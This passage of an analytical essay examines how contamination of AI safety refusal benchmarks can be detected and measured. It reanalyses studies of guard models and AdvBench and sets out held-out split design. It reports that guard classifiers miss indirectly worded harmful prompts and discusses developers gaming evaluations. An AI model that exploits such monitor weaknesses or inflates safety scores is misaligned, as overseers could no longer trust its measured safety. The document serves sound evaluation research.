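Refusals also make exposure harder to notice. A memorised answer to a trivia question can be distinctive, but a stock refusal is as likely after a new request as after a familiar one. In this stage, developers commonly train a chat model to predict only the answers, so training doesn't necessarily make the prompts more predictable. Asking the model to finish a prompt from its opening words fails if the model declines to write the rest of a harmful request.

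An experiment by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* supports this concern. They added test items to a small model's training data in several forms and compared the result with matched training runs without those items. Exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then items with shuffled words. An apparent trace from training on the answers alone turned out to be drift in the baseline.

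### Published order against shuffled order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for contamination of a whole dataset, with a guaranteed limit on the false positive rate. If the order of the items is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to any other. If it does, that is evidence that the file was in the training data.

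The tester splits the dataset into consecutive groups. For each group i, the tester computes:

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of the sᵢ is above zero. The test requires token probabilities but no access to the training data.

To check that the test worked, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, each with 500 to 1,533 items. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, including one made from TruthfulQA. It missed all three that appeared once, and in further trials the threshold for detection was around four copies. Oren and colleagues also ran the test on several open models and found little sign of contamination. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used the same test, reports that several multilingual test sets had contaminated three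 instruction-tuned models from Google, Meta and Mistral.

The test is poorly suited to the fraud suite. Oren and colleagues got their best results with 10 to 20 groups, or 50 to 100 items per group in their sets of 1,000. With 100 prompts, ten groups would have only ten prompts each.

The order of the prompts may not be arbitrary either. If the three authors list the five wordings of each topic together, almost any model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, because each request helps to predict the next. The test would then indicate contamination in a model that was never trained on the file. The authors can easily prevent this by shuffling the prompts before publishing them and telling readers that they did. Even then, the test detects only copies of the file in its published order, so it will miss contamination if a developer shuffles the prompts before training.

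### Comparing performance

By 2024 some researchers had switched from looking for the test items to looking for their effect on scores. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) calls a model contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its results on a similar reference benchmark would predict. The reference can be a rewording of the original items, a set of new items of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same task. A retro-holdout, a private test set written afterwards to match the original, could also serve as the reference.

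The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so ConStat uses other models to correct for this:

δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M)), where H(x) = F⁻¹(F_ref(x))

S(M) and S_ref(M) are the model's scores on the original and the reference benchmark. F and F_ref convert those scores into percentiles among the other models. H therefore takes the model's percentile on the reference benchmark and finds the score with the same percentile on the original. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually gets 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points. Resampling both the items and the other models shows how much of the difference could be due to chance.

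This approach needs only scores, so it works on closed models. In trials with deliberately contaminated models, it detected 98% of those whose gains did not extend to new items. But Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models, up to 2,000 items from each benchmark and about 1,000 synthetic items for comparison. They found inflation of 3 to 8 points on new items for well-known models. With 100 published prompts, 100 new ones and a refusal rate near 80%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 11 points from chance alone.

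Applying ConStat to refusal rates causes two more problems. If most models refuse 98% to 100% of the prompts, a model's percentile depends on one or two answers. ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so if they have all trained on AdvBench or very similar prompts, a model that did the same will look normal.

### Before and after the training cutoff

Another check that needs only a model's answers compares its results on items from before and after its training cutoff. Many researchers have taken a drop after the cutoff as a sign that the older items leaked. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that this drop can disappear when the questions are written differently.

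In one study, a language model wrote 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models did slightly better, by 2.2 points on average, on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs. The researchers then made a second kind of question by blanking out phrases in the papers' abstracts. On these questions, three of the models did worse after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Three older models did worse by 3.5 to 5.3 points on similar questions from another collection of papers. The smaller drops could be due to chance, but the larger ones are harder to explain that way.

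Zhang and colleagues also removed the drop from LiveCodeBench, a coding test known for showing it, by having a language model rewrite the problems without changing their solutions. The lack of a drop is therefore poor evidence that a test is clean. It may only mean that rewriting kept the model from recalling the source.

The method would be hard to use on the fraud suite. All its prompts came out on the same day, so the method can only compare models trained before that day with models trained after it. The newer models have probably also had more safety training, which could explain a higher refusal rate.

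### How much 100 prompts can reveal

"No evidence of contamination" can mean that a test is clean or that the check was too weak to notice. Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for telling these apart. For a check with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of success, the smallest detectable share of exposed items is:

α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of independent items, and e measures how well the detector works. To get e, the tester takes the difference between the detector's average scores for exposed and unexposed items and divides it by the standard deviation among the unexposed ones. The formula gives these results:

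| Independent items | Weak detector (e = 0.25) | Moderate (e = 0.5) | Strong (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 56% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 16% | 8% |

Shihab and colleagues warn against counting near-duplicates as separate items, so the row for 20 applies to the fraud suite's published topics. Even that row is optimistic, because it assumes that the tester already knows how the detector scores unexposed prompts. If the tester has to learn this from the suite's 10 private topics, a strong detector would need about 96% of the published topics to have been in the training data. This high threshold matters less if a developer trained on the whole published file, since every topic would then be exposed.

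The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes, those sizes failed in all nine experiments that had passed their validity checks. A planning method that simulates the actual test worked better, though it sometimes gives no answer. They also cite a study of 25 models in which contamination audits were correct in only 201 of 335 cases.

### What outsiders can conclude about a closed model

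Providers of closed models rarely reveal the probabilities of a prompt's tokens, which membership tests, CoDeC and the order test require. A search of the training data is also ruled out, leaving the canary string and comparisons of performance.

If the model completes the canary, the published file or something that quotes it was very probably in the training data, though this doesn't show whether that exposure raised the refusal rate. If the model refuses far more of the published prompts than of comparable new ones, its score on the published prompts does not generalise to new ones, whether or not contamination is the cause.

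A negative result is very weak evidence against contamination, since a contaminated model would probably produce one too. The entry for direct contamination on the authors' disclosure form therefore stays "unknown". The authors can make the entry more useful by adding when and where they published the prompts, which checks they ran, and how much exposure those checks could have detected.

They can also search a public training corpus such as Olmo's. If the fraud prompts are there, they are circulating in the kind of text developers train on, but this does not prove that a particular developer used them.

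The developer could remove much of the uncertainty by searching its data for the 100 published prompts and reporting the number of matches. Lu and colleagues needed only a short appendix paragraph to report their count.

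## What a gap between published and unseen prompts shows

The simplest comparison is the public-unseen gap, which is a model's score on published prompts minus its score on prompts it cannot have seen. Two studies of safety tests, from 2025 and 2026, found gaps of 57 and 83 points, and both offered contamination as an explanation.

The argument from such a gap to contamination has three steps:

1. The model does worse on the unseen prompts than on the published ones.
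2. The two sets of prompts are equally hard and ask for the same thing.
3. Therefore, exposure to the published prompts inflated the published score.

To establish that performance dropped, a tester needs enough prompts and good evidence that the new ones are really new. It is much harder to establish that the two sets match. If they don't, the gap combines several things:

gap = effect of exposure + difference between the sets + chance

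A single subtraction gives only the total.

Scores on two sets of prompts can differ a lot for reasons unrelated to exposure. *aiXamine* (2026), which describes a system for testing models, measured the difference between a model's scores on its best and worst categories within the same test. In the jailbreak tests, this difference averaged 47 points. We should expect a smaller difference between two categories picked at random. But test makers usually publish all their categories together, so exposure is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

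Systems can also do worse on published prompts than on unseen ones. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, built a small detector of jailbreaks and similar attacks, and tested one version on 50 private prompts and on 200 public ones from JailbreakBench. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.87 on the private prompts and 0.67 on the public ones. A language model wrote the private prompts, and they were probably easier, so the gap is not evidence that publication made JailbreakBench harder. In the insider-trading experiment in *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, some models also behaved worse with the published wording than with many of the new wordings.

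### Ten guard models

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, which are classifiers that flag harmful prompts before the main model runs or harmful answers afterward. Young used 1,300 published prompts from JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks and a set of ordinary conversations, and wrote 145 new prompts that were less directly worded. Accuracy was the share of prompts a guard model classified correctly, flagging harmful ones and passing benign ones.

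Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young reports that accuracy dropped for all the models and writes that Qwen3Guard's drop is consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks and may indicate contamination.

The published and new sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts, which can produce a gap regardless of wording. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that never flagged anything would score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 32 points, without having learned anything from either set.

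The mix of prompts affects every guard model that is better at passing benign prompts than at catching harmful ones. If such a model does equally well on both sets, it still has a gap of about:

0.32 × (accuracy on benign prompts − accuracy on harmful prompts)

The factor of 0.32 is the difference between the two sets' shares of benign prompts, which round to 38% and 7%. LlamaGuard-3-8B was right on 97.3% of the benign prompts and 21.8% of the harmful ones, so the different mix of prompts would by itself produce about 24 points of its 26-point gap.

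A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Young doesn't report that comparison, but the paper's tables allow an estimate. For Qwen3Guard, the steps are:

1. It was right on 91.0% of the 1,300 published prompts, or 1,183.
2. It was right on 33.8% of the 145 new prompts, or 49.
3. It was right on 91.2% of all 510 benign prompts, or 465.
4. If it did equally well on the 10 benign prompts in the new set, 9 of those 465 were new and 456 were published.
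5. This leaves 1,183 − 456 = 727 correct out of 800 published harmful prompts, or 91%.
6. It also leaves 49 − 9 = 40 correct out of 135 new harmful prompts, or 30%.

The estimated gap is therefore 61 points, slightly more than the reported 57. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the same steps give 178 of 800 published harmful prompts (22%) and 26 of 135 new ones (19%). That is a gap of about 3 points instead of 26.

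| Guard model | Reported gap | Published harmful prompts flagged | New harmful prompts flagged | Estimated gap on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 46 | 84% | 38% | 46 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 41 | 49% | 19% | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 39 | 49% | 23% | 26 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 28 | 34% | 25% | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26 | 22% | 19% | 3 |

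These figures are estimates partly because nobody outside the study knows how each guard model did on the 10 new benign prompts. Depending on those results, Qwen3Guard's gap could be anywhere from 53 to 62 points, and LlamaGuard-3-8B could have done anywhere from 3 points worse to slightly better on the new prompts than on the published ones. The paper's list of sources also adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445. The counts used here come from its table of errors, which has 800 published harmful prompts and 510 benign ones in all. With the 135 new harmful prompts, these add up to 1,445.

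A small gap is not a good reason to choose a guard model, because a model that flipped a coin would have no gap. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices against new attacks because they had the smallest reported gaps, 6.5 and 9.9 points. They flagged about half of the new harmful prompts, more than Qwen3Guard did, but each was also wrong on more than a third of the benign prompts.

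### What could explain Qwen3Guard's gap

Qwen3Guard's gap remains after the correction and is far too large to be chance. It is still unclear whether the new prompts match the published ones in difficulty and content, but their wording differs. Young argues that the published prompts are easy to catch because their language is explicit, while the new ones require an understanding of context. This is a good reason to expect lower scores on the new prompts even from a guard model never trained on a published benchmark.

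In Young's error table, the guard models' average error rate was 9% to 28% for the harmful categories of JailbreakBench, 57% and 55% for the two published collections of jailbreaks, and 77% to 97% for the five groups of new prompts. The type of prompt therefore makes a large difference even among published prompts, and publication alone does not make a prompt easy for guard models.

Some of the new prompts may be harmless requests. One of Young's examples is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a guard model should arguably let it through. The labellers of the new prompts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, but labellers can agree on a definition of harm that a guard model's developer does not share.

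Qwen3Guard's training may also explain the gap. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples. To create some of the prompts, the team listed words associated with each category of harm and had a language model write prompts containing them. This could teach a guard model to rely on explicit words, which less directly worded prompts tend to lack. The team also tried to prevent this by pairing harmful prompts with safe ones of similar structure, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

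Qwen3Guard also has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. Users can treat controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and the choice strongly affects the model's scores. On Aegis, a public set of prompts, the 8B version has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, it has 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Young describes how the study's software read safe and unsafe verdicts but does not mention the third label. A guard model might well call less directly worded prompts controversial, so counting that label as safe would have widened the gap.

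Another of Young's experiments also makes the gap harder to interpret. Young gave five of the guard models every prompt in seven different instruction templates, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point. Young takes this as evidence of real semantic understanding, but elsewhere attributes the gap to surface pattern matching. The two findings are compatible because a template changes only the text around a prompt. For the same reason, stability across templates is not evidence that a guard model understands harm.

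Young acknowledges that the gap cannot prove contamination and could also come from a shift in the kind of prompt, overfitting to a style or a real difference in ability. Young also gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts and warns that their author may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed. The results do support a narrower conclusion, that Qwen3Guard's accuracy on these published prompts does not carry over to less directly worded ones, which is still useful to anyone choosing a guard model.

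### Qwen3-8b and AdvBench

Wedd's *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You* draws a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison. Wedd gave Qwen3-8b, a small chat model from Alibaba, the first 60 AdvBench prompts and 60 new ones, and scored the answers with a keyword rule. The model complied with 9 of the 59 AdvBench prompts that produced a usable result (15.3%) and with 59 of the 60 new ones (98.3%).

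The new prompts could not have been in the model's training data, because Wedd wrote them in March 2026, after the model's release, and kept them private. The 83-point gap is also far larger than chance would produce. Wedd concludes that Alibaba's safety training most likely included AdvBench or material derived from it.

#### Domain and difficulty

Wedd's two sets of prompts differ in several ways. AdvBench consists of short, direct requests to a chatbot, while the new prompts are about robots and are longer, more detailed and less direct. A model that had never been trained on AdvBench could produce the same result if it had learned to refuse direct requests for harmful text.

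Wedd calls these explanations partly plausible, but replies that the new scenarios involve clear physical harm, which a well-aligned model should refuse in any setting. That is a fair criticism of Qwen3-8b, but it does not help explain the gap. A model can fail on robot scenarios because its developers never trained it on them, whether or not they trained it on AdvBench.

Wedd's research project, Failure-First, has published conflicting accounts of the evidence. One summary says the results suggest overfitting specific to Qwen3. A longer report compares AdvBench with the same new prompts on another model and calls the evidence for overfitting "inconclusive". It instead uses the term "sophistication gap", because the new prompts are a different and more sophisticated kind of attack. The longer report seems closer to what the data can support.

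#### The keyword scorer

Wedd acknowledges that the keyword rule is unreliable but argues that its errors cancel out, since the same rule scored the same model on both sets. They would cancel only if the rule were wrong equally often on both, which is unlikely. A chatbot refusing an AdvBench prompt tends to apologise, whereas a model controlling a robot might hedge or propose something harmless without apologising, and the rule would count that as compliance.

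Figures in *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026) support this. On a set of answers to robot scenarios, the keyword rule gave a compliance rate of 94%, while a model judge gave 72.4%. If the keyword rule overcounted by that much on the new prompts but not the published ones, the error would account for about 22 points of the 83-point gap.

The error could be larger than that. Across a mixed collection of answers, the model judge confirmed only 20.1% of the keyword rule's compliance verdicts. If that rate applied to Qwen3-8b, its compliance would be about 20% on the new prompts and 3% on AdvBench, a gap of 17 points. There is no particular reason to think it does, but finding out would require a better scorer.

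The AdvBench figure is also uncertain. In the longer Failure-First report, the same model complied with 2 of 60 AdvBench prompts (3.3%), also under keyword scoring. Failure-First's *Our First AdvBench Results* describes a different model whose answers sometimes lacked spaces, so keyword scoring missed phrases like "Icannot" and counted 4 of the model's 50 refusals as compliance. The post says the project needs a model judge's verdicts before anyone can cite its AdvBench figures.

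#### Another model as the baseline

Wedd answers these objections mainly by comparing Qwen3-8b with Nvidia's Nemotron-3-nano-30b, which complied with 43.3% of 30 AdvBench prompts and 76.7% of the new ones, a gap of 33 points. Wedd attributes this gap to the new prompts being harder to refuse, and the other 50 points of Qwen3-8b's gap to contamination.

The subtraction is valid only if harder prompts raise every model's compliance by the same number of points, which they rarely do. Nemotron already complied with 43% of AdvBench, so its gap could not have exceeded 57 points, while Qwen3-8b's could have reached 85. Even allowing for this ceiling, the two models seem to respond very differently to the new prompts, since the odds of compliance rose about 4-fold for Nemotron and more than 300-fold for Qwen3-8b. Differences in refusal training could produce that contrast whether or not AdvBench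 was in the training data.

No one knows whether Nvidia trained Nemotron on AdvBench. If it did, the 33-point gap does not measure difficulty alone. Because the test used only 30 AdvBench prompts, the gap also has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Its size depends on which new prompts the tester chooses. On a different private set of 15 prompts, Nemotron complied with none, so the gap reversed. With that set as the baseline, the subtraction would make no sense.

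#### Two figures for Trinity

Wedd presents a third model, Arcee's Trinity Large Preview, as a replication. The model complied with 11 of 30 AdvBench prompts, or 36.7%. For the new prompts, one table gives a compliance rate of 88.1% on 59 prompts and another gives 56.7% on 60, and the paper does not reconcile the two.

Trinity's gap is 51 points with the higher figure, which is strong evidence that it is less likely to refuse the new prompts. The lower figure gives a gap of 20 points with a margin of error of about 21, so chance could explain it. Readers need to know which figure is correct before they rely on the replication.

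Wedd also points out that Qwen3.5, a much larger model, complied with only 7.1% of 28 new prompts after a correction. The uncorrected rate was 46.4% because the keyword rule counted empty answers as compliance. But Wedd never tested Qwen3.5 on AdvBench, so we can't compare its compliance on published and new prompts. Its low rate suggests that Alibaba changed how it trains models to refuse, but is weak evidence about what was in Qwen3-8b's training data.

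### Separating exposure from wording

Wedd identifies a missing control, a set of new prompts that are as direct as AdvBench's but ask for different harmful things. A tester can compare these with AdvBench's prompts to see mainly the effect of exposure, and with new indirect prompts to see mainly the effect of wording.

The invented fraud suite has 50 private prompts in the same direct style as the published ones. Suppose that a model refuses 96% of the published prompts, 94% of the private ones, and 45% of the private ones after they are reworded less directly. The rewording accounts for 49 of the 51 points between the first and last figures, and the other 2 could easily be chance. A tester who compared only those two figures might suspect contamination.

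This control cannot detect distributional contamination because the same authors wrote both sets of direct prompts. It also assumes that the private topics are no harder than the published ones. The authors could make this assumption more credible by choosing the private topics at random, but the makers of most existing suites published everything.

### Building a twin for an old test

*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) proposed the retro-holdout for tests whose makers kept no items private at the start. A retro-holdout is a second, private version of the test that must pass checks that it is indistinguishable from the original.

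A new test set built to match a published one needs checking, as earlier work in image recognition shows. Researchers built a replica of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, and found that models were 11.7 percentage points less accurate on it. The drop remained after they adjusted for image quality using human judgments. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in that adjustment. After they measured quality again and corrected the bias, about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

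Haimes and colleagues built their twin for the Misconceptions category of TruthfulQA. They used only its non-adversarial questions, since TruthfulQA's makers had filtered the adversarial ones with a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. For each new question, a writer drew an original at random and imitated its topic, sentence structure and answer options without copying it. Under their guide, writers also reproduce the original set's rate of mistakes and avoid anything that became known after TruthfulQA's release. They did not use a language model to write the questions, so that no model's tendencies would influence them.

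The team then ran four tests for differences between the old and new sets:

| Test | What it checks | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Whether models from before TruthfulQA score the same on both sets | Differences of 1 to 3 points | 0 |
| Classifier | Whether a small language model can learn to tell the sets apart | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| Human judges | Whether people can pick out the one new question among three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
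| Similarity in meaning | Whether the questions in each set resemble one another to the same degree | p = 6.7% | p above 5% |

For the similarity test, the team converted each question and its answers into an embedding, then compared the real division into sets with 10,000 random reshuffles of all the questions. The p-value is the share of reshuffles at least as extreme as the real division. The new set passed all four tests, but it passed this one only narrowly.

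These tests can reject even a carefully matched set. In 2024, another team wrote GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems, to match the well-known test GSM8k, and used several human checks for similarity. Haimes and colleagues applied their similarity and classifier tests to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public, and those problems failed both. This doesn't mean that the accuracy drops of up to 13 points on GSM1k were false, but part of them could reflect a difference between the sets. Neither Young nor Wedd ran tests like these on their new prompts, which would probably have failed because of the change in wording.

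### What the TruthfulQA twin found

Haimes and colleagues tested twenty models on both sets, rotating the order of the answer options and asking each question at least five times. Some models scored up to 16 points higher on the published questions. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. It appeared in both open and closed models.

A gap between matched sets is much better evidence of exposure than a gap between unmatched sets, but it does not show how the exposure happened. A developer might have trained on the questions, or repeatedly chosen the version of a model that did best on TruthfulQA. Haimes and colleagues call all of this "evaluation gaming", though some of it could be accidental.

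They also compared their results with an earlier study that hid a wrong answer option in TruthfulQA questions and asked models to reproduce it. Mistral 7B did so exactly for 15% of questions, GPT-4 for 12% and GPT-3.5 for 10%. Ranking the models by score inflation gives the opposite order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that has memorised more of a test need not show a larger rise in its score.

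In an earlier version of the project, developed at a 2023 hackathon, Haimes, Philippon and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did not appear to have gamed TruthfulQA (*Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*). They handwrote 24 new questions for the same category and used GPT-4 to generate a separate set of 99. The newest GPT-4 model they tested scored 93% on the original questions, 93% on the generated ones and 75% on the handwritten ones.

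The generated questions were a poor control for GPT-4, since it had produced them and could probably answer them. They also seem to have been easier for newer models, as GPT-3.5 scored 88% on them and 64% on the originals. The team had dropped 27 of the 99 questions so that davinci-002, an older and weaker model, would score the same on both sets, but this did not make the sets equally difficult for stronger models.

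The handwritten questions gave a different answer, but the team set it aside because there were so few questions. The paper calls the 18-point difference statistically insignificant. But 18 correct out of 24 against 93 out of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.02 on a standard exact test, so the team had more reason for suspicion than it acknowledged. The 2024 version used only handwritten questions and checked similarity much more thoroughly. In the hackathon's check, GPT-4 picked out the new question in 7 of 14 groups of three, when guessing would give about 5. The 2024 version had 23 people make 230 such choices.

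### Limits of retro-holdouts

The difficulty test depends on models trained before the original test came out, and these are usually weak. A weak model might do equally badly on two tests even if one is much harder, so similar scores don't show that the tests are equally hard. Haimes and colleagues described this problem and tried to reduce it by giving the old models example questions, a more helpful prompt and several attempts at an answer. Even so, the margins of error were about 7 and 8 points for two of the three old models. If the new questions were 8 points harder, that would account for most of Mistral 7B's inflation and half of the largest inflation they found.

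This weakness would be worse in a twin of a refusal suite such as AdvBench. Many open models released before AdvBench had little or no refusal training, so they would comply with nearly every request in both sets. The sets would then pass the difficulty test even if they differed greatly.

Another problem is that the method treats the two sets as the same if none of the four tests finds evidence of a difference. With few items, the tests can miss even large differences, so a small twin passes more easily than a large one. Suppose the fraud suite's 100 published prompts have a twin of the same size, and an older model refuses about half of the prompts in each set. The difficulty test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 20 points. If the 20 topics are the independent units, the difference would have to be at least about 44 points.

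A better approach is an equivalence test, which sets the largest tolerable difference in advance, say 5 points, and then requires evidence that the real difference is smaller. This reverses the burden of proof, so a small sample makes a twin harder to approve. In a suite with 20 topics, twins would almost never pass.

A twin test set also has the original's faults. Haimes and colleagues note that TruthfulQA leans heavily towards Western culture, and their guide lists this as one of the patterns a faithful imitation must follow. Equal scores on both sets show only that exposure did not inflate the model's TruthfulQA score, and TruthfulQA may still be a poor measure of truthfulness.

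Finally, a twin takes a lot of skilled work and is useful only for a limited time. The computing for the whole project cost less than $1,000, but people had to write and revise the questions many times. Haimes and colleagues then released the new questions, parts of which had been on the web since January 1, 2024. The comparison is therefore guaranteed to be valid only for models with an earlier training cutoff, which excludes the models people use now. Making a twin is easier for a new suite than for an old one, because every model released so far predates the new suite's prompts. Its developers can check the twin's difficulty on strong models before publishing anything, or avoid most of the work by keeping some of the original prompts private.

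## Held-out splits: making, sizing and retiring them

A held-out split is a set of prompts drawn from the same source as the published ones and kept private. If the authors choose it at random before publishing anything, the private and published prompts differ only by chance and by whatever happens after publication. Nobody has to imitate old questions years later, as the makers of a retro-holdout do, and the likely size of the chance differences is easy to calculate.

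This makes a planned split the cleanest way to measure the gap between scores on public and unseen items, but it can miss inflation that affects both parts. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, for example, scores rose about equally on both halves, so a held-out split would have shown no gap.

### Making the split

For the invented fraud suite, the authors could proceed as follows:

1. Finish all 150 prompts and fix the scorer, so that later edits cannot change one part only.
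2. Group the prompts that belong together. Here each group is a topic with its five wordings.
3. Draw 10 of the 30 topics at random for the private part. If the topics fall into areas, such as investment fraud and fake charities, draw from each area separately.
4. Run several existing models on both parts and record each model's gap.
5. Publish the other 20 topics.

Drawing individual prompts instead of topics would ruin the split. If the authors picked 50 of the 150 prompts at random, about 26 of the 30 topics would have wordings on both sides, and nearly every private prompt would have a published rewording. A developer who trained on the published request for a fake charity appeal would also train the model to refuse the private version. The gap between the public and private scores would be close to zero even if the model had learned nothing about other kinds of fraud.

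Step 4 matters because a gap can exist before anyone has had a chance to train on the prompts. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, test whether agents carry out harmful tasks that take several steps, such as ordering a forged passport. They wrote 110 tasks in four versions each and published refusal rates for both the public and the private part:

| Model | Public tasks refused | Private tasks refused | Gap in points |
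|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 49.2% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 17.4% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% | 64.4% | 11.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 73.5% | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 66.7% | 18.5 |

All of these models came out before the suite did, so exposure cannot explain these gaps, but chance might. If the four versions of a task always succeed or fail together, the gap for Claude 3 Opus is only about two standard errors. The other Claude models faced the same tasks, so their gaps are not independent confirmation. The gap also depends on which result is compared. On the suite's main measure, a harm score for how much of the task the agent completes, Claude 3 Opus got 14.4% on the public tasks and 15.8% on the private ones.

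Without these figures, someone who found an 18-point gap in a later Claude model might easily have blamed contamination. The baseline should also come from similar models, since GPT-4o had almost no gap on the same tasks.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose that a model refuses 95% of the 100 published fraud prompts and 85% of the 50 private ones. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

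SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/50) ≈ 0.055

The 10-point gap is therefore 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, and its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 21 points. One answer could change whether the gap is significant. Since a model cannot refuse 42.5 prompts, the actual count would be 42 or 43, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 for 42 refusals and 0.11 for 43.

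To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the authors need about this many independent prompts in each part:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a model that refuses 95% of the published prompts, the formula gives:

| Refusal rate on private prompts | Gap in points | Prompts needed in each part |
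|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | about 430 |
| 85% | 10 | about 140 |
| 80% | 15 | about 70 |
| 75% | 20 | about 45 |

If the published part stays at 100 prompts, detecting the 10-point gap requires about 160 private ones. Dividing the existing 150 prompts evenly would lower the standard error only from 5.5 to 4.8 points. If all five wordings of a topic succeed or fail together, the standard error is about 12 points.

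Fifty private prompts can still reveal a large drop in score. If the prompts were independent, a test using them would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 18 points. A report of "no significant gap" should include a figure like this, so that readers know how large a gap the comparison could have missed.

### How a private set wears out

A private prompt usually stops being fully private the first time someone tests a closed model with it, because the company that runs the model receives the whole text and may log it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with school exams, where candidates remember little of the questions afterwards.

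Private safety prompts may be especially exposed to contamination, because a logged prompt is useful for training even without an answer key. If a company searches suspicious traffic for new safety training material, it will find these prompts.

Repeated testing can also make a private set less reliable, even if the developer never sees its prompts. Suppose a team sends 20 versions of a model for testing on the 50 private prompts, each version would refuse 85% of such requests in the long run, and the versions' errors are independent. The best of the 20 will score about 94% on average by luck alone. If the team releases that version, the 10-point gap nearly disappears, although the model is no safer than the other 19. Versions of one model tend to make the same errors, which reduces but does not remove this effect.

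The authors can leak prompts themselves, for example by using a private one as an illustration in a paper or talk. The five wordings of a topic are so similar that printing one exposes them all. Illustrations should come from the published part.

Test writers should decide in advance when to retire their private prompts. They can log every run, noting which company received the prompts, and limit the number of runs. Large suites can hold prompts in reserve and replace the used ones in batches. Ten private topics are too few to divide, so the fraud suite's writers would do better to use them all for one round, publish them, and write new ones for the next.

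### Three real arrangements

MLCommons' AILuminate tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, and its private set is far larger than any small team could write. According to the *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons' suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test needed, to fill both a practice test and a hidden official one. MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its answers to neutral questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a held-out set for tracking overfitting to the public examples.

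| Suite | Available to others | Private | Use of the private part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | 1,200 prompts openly, 10,800 more on request | 12,000 | MLCommons runs the official test |
| MASK | 1,000 examples | 500 | Scale's leaderboard |
| AgentHarm | 44 tasks for tuning, 264 for testing | 132 | Only on models that run without the provider logging the prompts |

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLCommons drew the practice and private sets, each of 12,000 prompts, at random from the same pool. Suppliers could write some prompts as variants of a seed prompt. If MLCommons drew prompts individually instead of keeping variants together, some private prompts will closely resemble prompts in the practice set.

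MLCommons does not let developers run the official test on demand, and it plans to add new prompts from time to time and compare results on old and new ones. Anyone publishing results from an out-of-date version of the test must call them "obsolete". Developers who break its rules can be permanently banned. But Ghosh and colleagues list measures that MLCommons had not adopted, including searching the internet for leaked test prompts.

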